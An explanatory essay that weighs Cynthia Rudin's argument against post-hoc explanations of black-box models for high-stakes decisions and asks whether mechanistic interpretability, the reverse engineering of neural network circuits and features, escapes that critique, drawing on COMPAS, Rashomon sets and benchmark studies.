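# Whether mechanistic interpretability escapes the case against explaining black boxes

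## Black boxes, explanations and reverse engineering

Interpretability research is the study of how machine learning models arrive at their outputs. It matters most when an output affects somebody's life and nobody involved can tell why the model produced it, as when a court uses a risk score to decide on bail or a hospital uses a network to read X-rays. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that such decisions call for models people can understand directly, and that explaining an opaque model after the fact is a poor and sometimes dangerous substitute. Other researchers, in a field called mechanistic interpretability, have tried to reverse engineer the computation inside opaque networks. It is not obvious whether Rudin's case against explanations also applies to their work.

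### What a network consists of

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, and adds up the results. In many networks, the neuron passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The number it passes on is called its activation.

Suppose a neuron takes input from two earlier ones, with a weight of 2 for the first and −1 for the second. If the earlier activations are 3 and 1, the total is 6 − 1, and the neuron's activation is 5. If they are 1 and 4, the total is −2 and the activation is 0. A neuron can excite another through a positive weight or inhibit it through a negative one. Once a network is trained, its weights stay fixed, while its activations change with the input.

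Training a neural network starts with more or less random weights, which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts so that the network's outputs on a large set of examples come closer to the desired ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that people therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The engineers who built a network can print every number in it and still not know which ones lead it to label a photograph "husky".

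### Complicated and secret models

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. According to Rudin, the model may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks usually are, or its owner may keep it secret. Rudin's example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without any standard machine learning algorithm, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could follow it if the company published it. Some models, including many commercial language models, are both too complicated and secret.

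An outsider can start examining the parts of a complicated model if it is open, because its variables and form are known, but may not even be able to run a secret model on test cases. Rudin adds that secrecy gives vendors a reason to make their models complicated, because a rival could work out a very simple one from its outputs.

Mechanistic interpretability is a response to complexity alone. It needs the weights, and where a company withholds them, outsiders cannot begin.

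### Three responses to opacity

One response is to use a model simple enough to read. Rudin gives a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS produced from Florida data to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. A judge could apply the list without a computer and see, for example, that it predicts arrest for a 22-year-old with two priors but not for a 40-year-old with the same record.

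A model like this is inherently interpretable, which means its designers constrained its form so that people can see from the model itself how it reaches its outputs. Brevity is one possible constraint, but Rudin also includes models whose predictions must rise whenever a particular variable rises, and models that simply add up separate contributions from each variable. She thinks no single definition of interpretability could serve every field.

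Another response keeps the black box and adds a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model produced after training. This is often a surrogate model, a second model built to imitate the first and studied in its place. A bank might fit a short rule to its lending network's decisions on ten thousand applicants, then report that the network treats people who are behind on their current credit as more likely to default. For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, or saliency map. Software calculates how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then brightly colours the pixels with the largest effect. In a photograph of a dog, these might be the pixels around the head.

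Rudin's main complaint is that such explanations lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the model's computation as well as its outputs. The bank's rule could match the network's outputs for nearly every applicant while relying on different variables. A heat map shows which pixels matter but not what the network does with them.

The remaining response is to reverse engineer the network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, did this with parts of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They found a neuron in a middle layer that responds to cars. They examined the weights leading into it and saw that window detectors excite it from the upper part of the region it covers, and wheel detectors from the lower part. This small result covers one neuron, but it concerns how the network detects a car, which a heat map over a photograph could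 not show.

### The compiled program

Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from research based on saliency maps. Most interpretability research on images relied on these maps at the time, but doubts about them were growing, and they are among the techniques that Rudin criticises. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, traces its first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles that Olah and other researchers at the AI company OpenAI published between March 2020 and April 2021. *Zoom In* was the first article in the series.

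The meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" has since loosened. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current uses. The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, and a broader one covers any study of a network's weights or activations. The other two are social. One refers to work by members of a particular community, and the other to all interpretability research by people who find the label useful. Rudin's objections are about methods, so they are relevant to the technical senses. Barez and colleagues keep close to the strictest sense, requiring researchers both to examine the model's internals and to intervene on them to establish cause and effect.

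Olah's group explained the aim by comparing networks to software. A programmer writes source code, with named variables that other programmers can understand, and a compiler turns it into binary instructions that a processor can run but hardly anyone can read. Reverse engineers work back from the binary towards something readable. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared a network's weights to the compiled instructions and its neurons to the registers in which a program stores values. Researchers have to work out what each neuron represents, much as reverse engineers have to invent names for a program's stored values.

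Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, extended the comparison into an argument for mechanistic interpretability. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the number of values in each input, so nobody can learn how the network behaves on all of them by testing them one at a time. The same is true of software, but reverse engineers can study the code, which is a finite description of what a program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights, and Olah warned that understanding a network should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program and would not produce a short explanation.

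The comparison with software fails in one respect, which Olah raised in a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Programmers turn a goal into source code, which is then compiled into a binary, whereas training turns a goal directly into weights. Someone who decompiles a program could in principle check the result against the original source code, but a network has no original, and there is no guarantee that a readable version exists.

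### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally. As a simple example, each curve detector in InceptionV1 is a neuron whose activation rises when the image contains a curve in a certain orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. When Olah and colleagues gradually rotated such an image, the neuron's activation fell and the detector for the next orientation became active. A feature can also be a direction, which is a fixed weighted sum of several neurons' activations, such as 0.6 times one plus 0.8 times another. Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Olah was dissatisfied with the obvious one, a property that people can articulate, because it excludes any feature that humans do not understand.

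A circuit is a part of a network, with its connections, that carries out an identifiable task. The window detectors, the wheel detectors, the car neuron and the weights between them form a circuit. Language models contain circuits too. Given the text "ABABA", a model can predict that B comes next because one component locates an earlier A and another picks up the letter that followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that even this well-known circuit covers only part of the path from input to output. A complete account would also need to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from the letter it picked up to its prediction.

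Some neurons stand for more than one feature, which complicates reverse engineering. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues could find no property that all three share. If a neuron that stands for five features connects to another that stands for five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

The leading account of such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. For example, the layer after the car neuron has no pure car detector, and the car feature is spread across several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Later layers can still tell the two apart because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph. A space of n dimensions also has only n directions at exact right angles but exponentially many that are nearly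 at right angles, which leaves room for the extra features. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because neurons with several meanings can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

If features do overlap, researchers need some way to separate them. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Write h for the activations of one layer, D for the dictionary and z for the strengths of the features in it. Training looks for a D, and a way of computing z from h, that make

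‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

as small as possible on average. The first term is the error in rebuilding h. The second adds up the strengths in z and so pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. For a layer of 1,000 neurons the dictionary might hold 8,000 features, with a few dozen active on any one input. Applied to the overlapping cars and dogs, an autoencoder that worked well would replace a scatter of half-active dog neurons with a single entry, which a researcher could label "car" after looking at the images that activate it most. The rebuilt activations only approximate the real ones, and the autoencoder is itself another trained model.

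Finding a feature or circuit does not establish that the network relies on it, so researchers test this by interfering with the network. In ablation, they switch off part of the network, or fix it at an average value, to see what changes. When Olah's group removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks from an image network, the network began to misclassify animals facing right.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. A researcher runs the Colosseum sentence but replaces one component's activations with those recorded during the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer switches to Paris, that component carries information that helps decide the city. If the answer stays Rome, either the information passes through other components or patching this one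 alone is not enough to change the answer.

Such experiments do much more than fit a rule to a bank's lending decisions, but they still take place after training, on networks that nobody designed to be read. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) contrasts mechanistic interpretability with methods that score the importance of inputs, yet still classifies it as post-hoc, a label whose meaning is disputed. Rudin wrote before the Circuits thread began and argued against surrogate models and heat maps. Does reverse engineering share the faults that Rudin found in them?

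## The argument for replacing black boxes with interpretable models

Rudin gives five reasons for not basing a high-stakes decision on a black box with an explanation attached. As premises, they run roughly as follows:

1. An interpretable model can usually be as accurate as a black box, at least on data whose variables mean something to people.
2. Post-hoc explanations are not faithful to what the black box computes.
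3. Even a correct explanation often leaves out too much to be useful.
4. People struggle to combine a black box's output with relevant facts that its data do not include.
5. A black box plus an explanation is a complicated arrangement that invites human error.

The conclusion is that people making such decisions should use an inherently interpretable model wherever a good one is possible.

The argument depends mostly on its premise about accuracy. Even small drawbacks rule out a black box if a readable model predicts just as well, but if the black box predicts better, somebody has to decide how many extra mistakes to accept for the sake of readability. Rudin denies only that this trade-off is inevitable. Some application might need a complete black box, but Rudin had not come across one in work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit.

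### COMPAS against three rules

CORELS derived its three rules for predicting rearrest from data on Broward County, Florida. They use only a person's age, sex and number of prior offences, and they look like a rule of thumb, but CORELS found them by searching for the rule list f that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[f misclassifies person i] + λ × size(f)

Here n is the number of people in the training data, and the sum counts those the list classifies wrongly. The size is the number of if-then rules, here three, and λ is the penalty for each rule. With λ at 0.01, a fourth rule would be worth adding only if it cut the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists without checking them. According to Rudin, it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Knowing that a list is the best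 of its kind is useful when it performs badly, because the cause must then be the limits on its form and not the search.

COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, yet Rudin reports that it and the three rules have similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests on the Broward County data. But COMPAS is not a machine learning model, so matching it does not show that a short list of rules can match the best machine learning models. Later work by Rudin's group partly addresses this objection. In *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted the leaves, or end points, that a decision tree needs to equal black-box accuracy. It needed 9 for the Broward data, 5 for another dataset known as COMPAS, and between 4 and 10 for six more datasets on reoffending and credit.

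In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants were supposed to build a black box that predicts loan default and then explain it. Rudin and collaborators entered an interpretable model instead and won one of the prizes. Rudin says the interpretable and black-box models performed equally well.

Rudin also thinks interpretability can raise accuracy over the life of a project. A team predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid had messy records, some going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The large gains came from reading the models to find errors and false assumptions in the data, then fixing them. Most benchmarks cannot detect this benefit because they hold the data fixed.

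### The Rashomon set

Rudin argues that three rules can perform as well as a model with 130 inputs because many models fit the same data, without claiming that the world is simple underneath. The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of models the Rashomon effect, after a Kurosawa film in which four characters give very different accounts of the same crime.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea precise. Take a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Write L̂(f) for the error of model f on the training data and f̂ for the model with the lowest error. The Rashomon set is

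{ f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

where θ is a small tolerance that the analyst picks. If the best model is wrong about 30% of people and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong about 31% or fewer.

A finite dataset can rarely single out one model, so many different models may fit it almost equally well. If there are enough of them, they fill whole regions of the class of models being considered. If every complicated model in the class also has a simple one nearby that makes almost the same predictions, then any wide enough region of models that fit well must contain some simple ones.

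Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with a class of 100,000 models, of which 1% are good. If the simple models were a random sample from the class, 526 of them would have a more than 99% chance of including a good one. If only 0.1% of the class were good, it would take 5,156. They acknowledge that nobody chooses simple models at random. The calculation is only relevant to real models if the simple ones are spread through the class about as evenly as a random sample would be.

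The argument is weakest here, because a large Rashomon set could consist entirely of unreadable models if all the simple models predict badly. The theorem rules this out by assuming that simple models can approximate complicated ones, and that a small change in a model makes only a small change in its error. Semenova and colleagues admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. As an easier check, they suggest comparing several different algorithms on the same dataset. If the algorithms reach about the same accuracy, the Rashomon set is probably large. An analyst who sees this has good reason to search for an interpretable model, but may not find one.

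### Why noisy data favour simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, the same group (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed that Rashomon sets are so often large because of noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes. For example, whether someone is arrested again may depend on whether they find a job after release, which nobody knows when the prediction is made. In their account, noise leads to simple models in four steps.

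Noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of people, and then each recorded outcome flips with probability 0.2. The model disagrees with 26% of the resulting records (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). An error that occurs with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.

Greater variance tends to widen the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new cases. An analyst who tests models on held-out data will see this gap and move to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, because added complexity increases the number of bad models faster than the number of good ones. The analyst may then find an even simpler model that performs well.

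Semenova and colleagues proved that several kinds of noise increase the variance. They also proved, under some assumptions about the data, that shallower trees have a larger share of good models, and they observed this pattern in trees or linear models on 19 datasets. When they added noise to 12 datasets by flipping up to a quarter of the labels, the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental and that they lack a tight set of theoretical bounds.

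Boner and colleagues worked out how strongly noise favours simplicity. If each label flips with probability ρ, a model with error L on the clean labels has an expected error of (1 − 2ρ)L + ρ on the noisy ones. Noise therefore shrinks the differences between models' errors but leaves the penalty on size unchanged. Dividing through by 1 − 2ρ and dropping the constant shows that minimising noisy error plus λ × size is the same as minimising

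L + [λ / (1 − 2ρ)] × size

If λ is 0.01 and ρ is 0.25, the effective penalty for each rule doubles to 0.02. The noise therefore removes a rule that improves clean accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which would otherwise have stayed in the list.

This theorem shows that the best penalised model never becomes more complex as noise increases. Boner and colleagues also prove that whenever the model becomes simpler, it fits the clean data less well. The theorem does not show that the simpler model would match a black box; that has to be measured.

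The argument is also weaker where the input nearly determines the outcome. Rudin acknowledges in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that the Rashomon effect may be smaller in problems without noise. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin and colleagues write that cases with extremely small Rashomon sets are easy to construct, although most real tabular datasets seem to have large ones. Unlike rearrest or loan default, whether a clear photograph shows a husky involves hardly any noise, so the noise theorems give little reason to expect a simple model to classify photographs well.

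### Tests of the accuracy trade-off

Researchers have tested the accuracy premise mostly on tabular data, which are arranged in rows and columns. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) credits the statistician David Hand with an early finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. That is encouraging, but the remaining few per cent could matter a great deal in medicine.

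Newer interpretable models come closer to the accuracy of black boxes. A generalised additive model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results, so a doctor can see how much a patient's age contributes to the predicted risk. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

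*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found almost no gap in performance between an additive model and more complex ones. The additive model, an explainable boosting machine, scored 0.8430. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.8439, and TabICL, a large pretrained network, scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as negligible, and by that standard the additive model was no worse than any competitor. It also scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

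Plain linear models do much worse. In the benchmark *TabArena* (2025), the best linear entry had an Elo rating of 919, against 1569 for the leader, a neural network called RealMLP. Elo ratings express how often one competitor should beat another. A 400-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 91% (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026), so RealMLP's 650-point lead corresponds to roughly 98%. Pretrained networks have since taken the top places in the benchmark. On the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 51 datasets and 99 methods, the leading network wins about 95% of its comparisons.

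These results are evidence against the view that a linear model is always good enough. But an Elo rating counts narrow and wide wins equally, so a method could win nearly every comparison by margins too small to matter to a court or hospital. The ratings of linear models are also a poor guide to how well the best interpretable models perform, because linear models, unlike additive ones, cannot represent a risk that falls with age and then rises.

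Some studies did find a cost when they compared more capable interpretable models with black boxes:

- In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a direct response to Rudin, a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so the black box would rank about 17 more pairs correctly in every 1,000.
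- *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for allocating donated kidneys that settles 93.5% of cases with readable rules. Its decisions cost 9.1% more on average than those of XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, on a scale that weighs the system's mistakes.
- *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a comparison on 16 tasks from drug research, in which opaque combinations of models were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, though by a limited margin.

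The kidney result is probably the most awkward for Rudin, because the stakes are extremely high and the penalty for using the rules is not trivial. Most of that penalty came from kidneys for which the system had only one certification of its decision, and there was almost none for those with two.

One likely source of such gaps is interaction between variables, as when a drug is dangerous only for older patients with poor kidney function. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models perform worse where interactions among many variables dominate, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Designers can add interaction terms, but each one makes the model harder to read.

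Another approach is to make a neural network more readable. *XNNTab* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into a network for tabular data. The network beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and was slightly behind XGBoost on one of them. If its features are readable, this supports Rudin's claim that interpretability need not reduce performance much, even though the standard interpretable models did worse.

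Choosing an interpretable model also takes work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, tended to be best at predicting numbers. For predicting categories, there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's properties did not reliably predict which method would do best. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train. Rudin concedes that interpretable models demand more computation and expertise, but considers that a small burden compared with the harm a flawed decision can do.

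Rudin warns that published comparisons exaggerate the advantage of new black boxes, because researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to people who publish interpretable models. *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The evidence from tabular data suggests that interpretable models are often about as accurate as black boxes and sometimes less accurate. Since nobody can reliably tell in advance, it makes sense to fit both kinds of model and measure the difference. There is much less evidence for images and text, although Rudin reports that prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing its parts with learned examples, are about as accurate as the networks they are based on.

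### How a surrogate can name the wrong cause

The premise about faithfulness does not depend on how accurate the black box is. Suppose a black box predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences and is not given race as an input. Suppose also that 80 of 100 defendants from one racial group have more than three priors, compared with 20 of 100 from another, perhaps because police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily. A surrogate that predicts rearrest for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second matches the black box's predictions for 160 of the 200 defendants.

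The surrogate therefore matches 80% of the black box's outputs by applying a rule based on race, which the black box does not use. A lawyer who relied on the surrogate would tell a defendant that the black box had predicted rearrest because of their race. Changing only the defendant's recorded race would flip the surrogate's prediction but not the black box's.

Rudin thinks something similar happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS does not appear to be linear. If its scores drop steeply with age among young people and then level off, a straight line will be wrong at some ages, and the model's race variable can absorb part of that error if the racial groups differ in age. Rudin shows only that ProPublica's model could not establish that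 COMPAS uses race, not that COMPAS ignores it.

ProPublica's defenders might reply that a large difference in scores between racial groups matters whether or not race is an input. This is a good point about fairness, but it concerns only the outputs. Rudin suggests calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Making the surrogate agree with the black box more often would not solve the problem. A surrogate that agrees in 90% of cases is still wrong in one case out of ten, and Rudin stresses that the user may not know which cases those are. Rudin also holds that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. The race example is more worrying than these errors, because a surrogate could agree with the black box on every case in the data and still use different variables.

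The 2026 response to Rudin measured something close to this agreement. It turned explanations back into predictors, found that little accuracy was lost, and concluded that an accurate black box with explanations performs well. But a predictor built on race in the example above would also do well on this test. The response acknowledges the related problem that an explanation spread over forty variables would score well but be useless to a practitioner.

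### Explanations that omit too much or disagree

An explanation can be correct but too incomplete to be much help. Rudin's example is a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heat maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look nearly the same, because heat maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which makes that map look like a good explanation of the network's answer.

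The obvious objection is that heat maps are crude and that better methods could convey more. Rudin says similar arguments apply to other kinds of explanation but does not develop them, so this premise generalises from a rather narrow base. Rudin also allows that a post-hoc explanation can be useful. One network for reading chest X-rays had learned to rely on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of equipment rather than the state of the patient's lungs. Rudin thinks an explanation of the black box would have been enough to expose this. A radiologist who saw a heat map with a bright patch over a printed word would know that something was wrong.

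Explanations of the same prediction can also conflict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what they would count as a disagreement and used the answers to define measures of it. They applied six popular explanation methods to eight models, using four real-world datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. For a rejected loan applicant, one method might put most of the weight on debt and another on income.

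Two methods can disagree and both be right, because they may answer different questions. One might estimate what happens if income changes slightly, while the other compares the applicant with an average one. But the loan officer still has to give the applicant a reason and has no principled way to choose between the two methods.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes an attempt to reduce disagreement between explanation methods by rewarding a model during training when the methods agree about it. This lets developers control how much the methods disagree. It is less clear that it makes the explanations more faithful, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

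Interpretable models can also conflict. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) shows that different algorithms for fitting additive models can reveal different patterns in the same data. But each additive model is an exact account of its own predictions, so a conflict between two of them raises doubts about the world, not about how either model works. Conflicting explanations of a black box leave its workings in doubt. Rudin regards having many good models as an advantage because an expert can pick the one that makes the most sense, though this is less reassuring for someone hoping to learn what causes crime or disease.

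There is also some evidence that readable models do not always help people as much as expected. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* summarises a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. This agrees with Rudin, but the study also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable than black boxes.

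### Outside information and human error

The COMPAS score does not account for how serious the current crime is. According to Rudin, judges are supposed to combine the score with the seriousness of the crime themselves, and many may not know that the score leaves it out. Anyone who read the three rules from Florida would see that they do not mention the current charge.

But knowing that a fact is missing does not tell a judge how much to adjust for it, and the three rules are no better than COMPAS here. A scoring system might help, because it gives a few points for each factor, as doctors' risk scores do, so a judge could at least compare the missing fact with the factors that already carry points. Judges could also learn what COMPAS ignores without being able to follow its calculation, if its owner published a list of its inputs.

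The last premise is about mistakes. Someone has to enter the 130 or so answers that COMPAS needs. If each has an independent 1% chance of containing a typing error, the chance that a form has at least one is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

so about 73% of forms would contain an error. With the three inputs to the Florida rules, the figure is about 3%. Not every error would change the score, but Rudin reports that typing errors have sometimes decided bail outcomes, so two people with identical histories could receive different treatment by accident.

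The calculation depends only on the number of hand-typed inputs. A readable additive model with 130 hand-typed variables would have the same problem, while a deep network that receives images straight from a scanner would not. Typing errors are therefore a reason to prefer models with few hand-typed inputs, rather than interpretable models as such.

Rudin also argues that anyone who adds an explanation model to a black box has two models to troubleshoot. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* describes such a problem with LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a small linear model around it. The most obvious way of reading LIME's output reversed every one of these linear models, so that factors which raised the prediction appeared to lower it. The researchers caught the mistake during development and wrote an automatic test to prevent it from recurring.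 A hospital or court that installed the same software might not run such a test.

### Surrogates, complexity and secrecy

Rudin's premises concern different features of a black box and its explanation, so a new method could escape some of them but not others.

- **Accuracy** concerns complexity. If a simple model predicts equally well, nobody needs the complicated one, however good its explanation is.
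- **Unfaithful explanations** are mainly a problem with surrogates, which can match a model's outputs without sharing its computation.
- **Missing detail** is a problem with post-hoc explanations generally, and Rudin's evidence for it comes from heat maps.
- **Outside information** concerns secrecy when people cannot find out which inputs a model uses, as with COMPAS. It concerns complexity when they know the inputs but cannot follow how the model combines them.
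- **Human error** has two sources. Typing errors increase with the number of inputs, which is one form of complexity, and the need to debug a second model comes from surrogates. Secrecy makes both kinds of error harder for outsiders to catch.

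## Whether reverse engineering counts as post-hoc explanation

Reverse engineering a network starts after training, so its explanations are post-hoc in the plainest sense. That doesn't mean Rudin's objections apply to them, because researchers use "post-hoc" in at least three ways. It can mean that the explanation was produced after training, that a second model supplies it (as when a short rule stands in for a bank's lending network), or that it only has to agree with the model's outputs. ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS scores was post-hoc in all three ways, but many explanations are not.

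### Where the term comes from

The usual source for the term "post-hoc explanation" is *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton thought that researchers were calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He divided their claims into those about transparency, meaning how a model works, and those about post-hoc explanation, meaning what else people can learn from it.

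On this account, a model can be transparent because a person could work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, because each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, or because people understand its training algorithm well enough to prove, say, that it always reaches the same solution. Post-hoc explanations include written justifications, pictures of what a network has learned, heat maps, and comparisons with similar cases, such as earlier tumours that produced similar activations in the network.

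Only some post-hoc explanations need a second model. Researchers have trained a separate network to put a game-playing program's strategy into words, and Lipton warned that its plausible commentary might not describe the program's decisions faithfully. But explaining a diagnosis by finding similar tumours takes only the original network's activations, and software calculates a heat map directly from the original network.

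The pictures included some from a 2015 project by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, who altered images to strengthen the activations of chosen neurons and found dog faces all over the results. So the original list of post-hoc methods already included work by Olah, who later coined the term "mechanistic interpretability".

Circuit researchers nevertheless ask how a model works, which is Lipton's question about transparency. Lipton conceded that transparency and post-hoc explanation overlap, because some post-hoc techniques try to work out what a model's parameters do, which is an aim of transparency. Someone who studies the weights leading into InceptionV1's car neuron is therefore using a post-hoc technique to make the model more transparent.

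Later writers who cite Lipton lost this subtlety in opposite ways. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), post-hoc explanations do not try to reveal how a model functions, only how it behaved and why, which would exclude circuits. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) describes post-hoc explanations as uncovering the importance of a model's parameters, which would include circuits.

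Rudin uses "explanation" narrowly, to mean a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour, so a circuit traced in the original weights would not count as one. But Rudin also criticises heat maps, which need no separate model, so a method can fall outside this definition and still have the faults Rudin complains about.

### Five examples

| | Produced after training | Relies on a second model | Judged only by outputs |
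|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a trained decision tree | Yes | No | No |
| Decompiling a program | Yes, after compilation | No, it translates the original | No |
| Tracing a circuit by hand in the original weights | Yes | No | Depends on how researchers test it |
| Reading a sparse autoencoder's features | Yes | Yes | No, it has to match activations |
| Fitting a linear model to outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

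Nobody can read a decision tree until an algorithm has produced it, so timing cannot be what makes an explanation unfaithful. Readability also doesn't have to be designed, since a tree with nine leaves is readable even if its maker cared only about accuracy. This weakens a possible defense of the timing test, that it is shorthand for design because somebody usually limits a tree's size so that people can follow it. Lipton points out that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

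Decompiling is harder to classify because it produces a second text, and the answer depends on how that text is produced. Someone who had seen only the outputs of a program that alphabetises names could write another program that produced identical lists by a different method, whereas a decompiler works from the program's instructions and would recover the method actually used. The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* draws the same contrast for networks, between training a small, readable model to approximate a large one and analysing the large one to write out the algorithm it implements.

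Tracing a circuit by hand resembles decompiling, because researchers read the network's own weights, such as the one between a wheel detector and the car neuron, without using a second model. Testing a proposed circuit is less clearly like decompiling. If researchers run the circuit on its own and check only that it gives the same answers as the full network, they are judging it by its outputs, and ProPublica's model could be judged in much the same way.

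A sparse autoencoder is a second model, but researchers can use one to form a hypothesis and then test it in the original network. Barez and colleagues take this view of probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A probe alone shows that the activations contain the information. It becomes part of a mechanistic analysis once researchers change the activations along the direction it found and observe the effect. Using a second model to suggest hypotheses does much less harm than treating its output as the final evidence.

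### The case for a separate category

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that mechanistic interpretability is neither interpretability by design nor post-hoc explanation. Under their "Explanatory View", a network that performs well on new data already contains explanations of its own behaviour, in the form of computations over its learned representations, and the researcher's job is to extract them.

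This gives them a strict standard of faithfulness. Write xᵢ for the network's activations at layer i, and sᵢ for the values that an explanation predicts there. The explanation is "explanatorily faithful" over a set of inputs to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

"Behavioural faithfulness" requires only that an explanation match a system's output. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 4 by keeping a running total: 1, 3, 6, 10. Someone explains it with the formula n(n + 1)/2, which multiplies 4 by 5 to get 20, then halves that to get 10. The explanation is behaviourally faithful because the formula gives the right answer for every n, but it is wrong about how the program works, since the program never computes 20.

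Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. The explanation must be about the network itself, not the larger software system around it, and must refer to things that really exist in the network. It must trace causes step by step without gaps, and evidence must be able to refute it. The field aims to meet these conditions, but its results usually fall short, and even the well-known circuit for continuing "ABABA" has gaps.

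Their argument for a separate category depends on how they define post-hoc methods, which they describe as creating explanations that seem to correlate well with a model's behaviour. Under that definition, reverse engineering is not post-hoc. But they cite Lipton for the older two-way division, and Lipton's post-hoc category was never limited to correlations.

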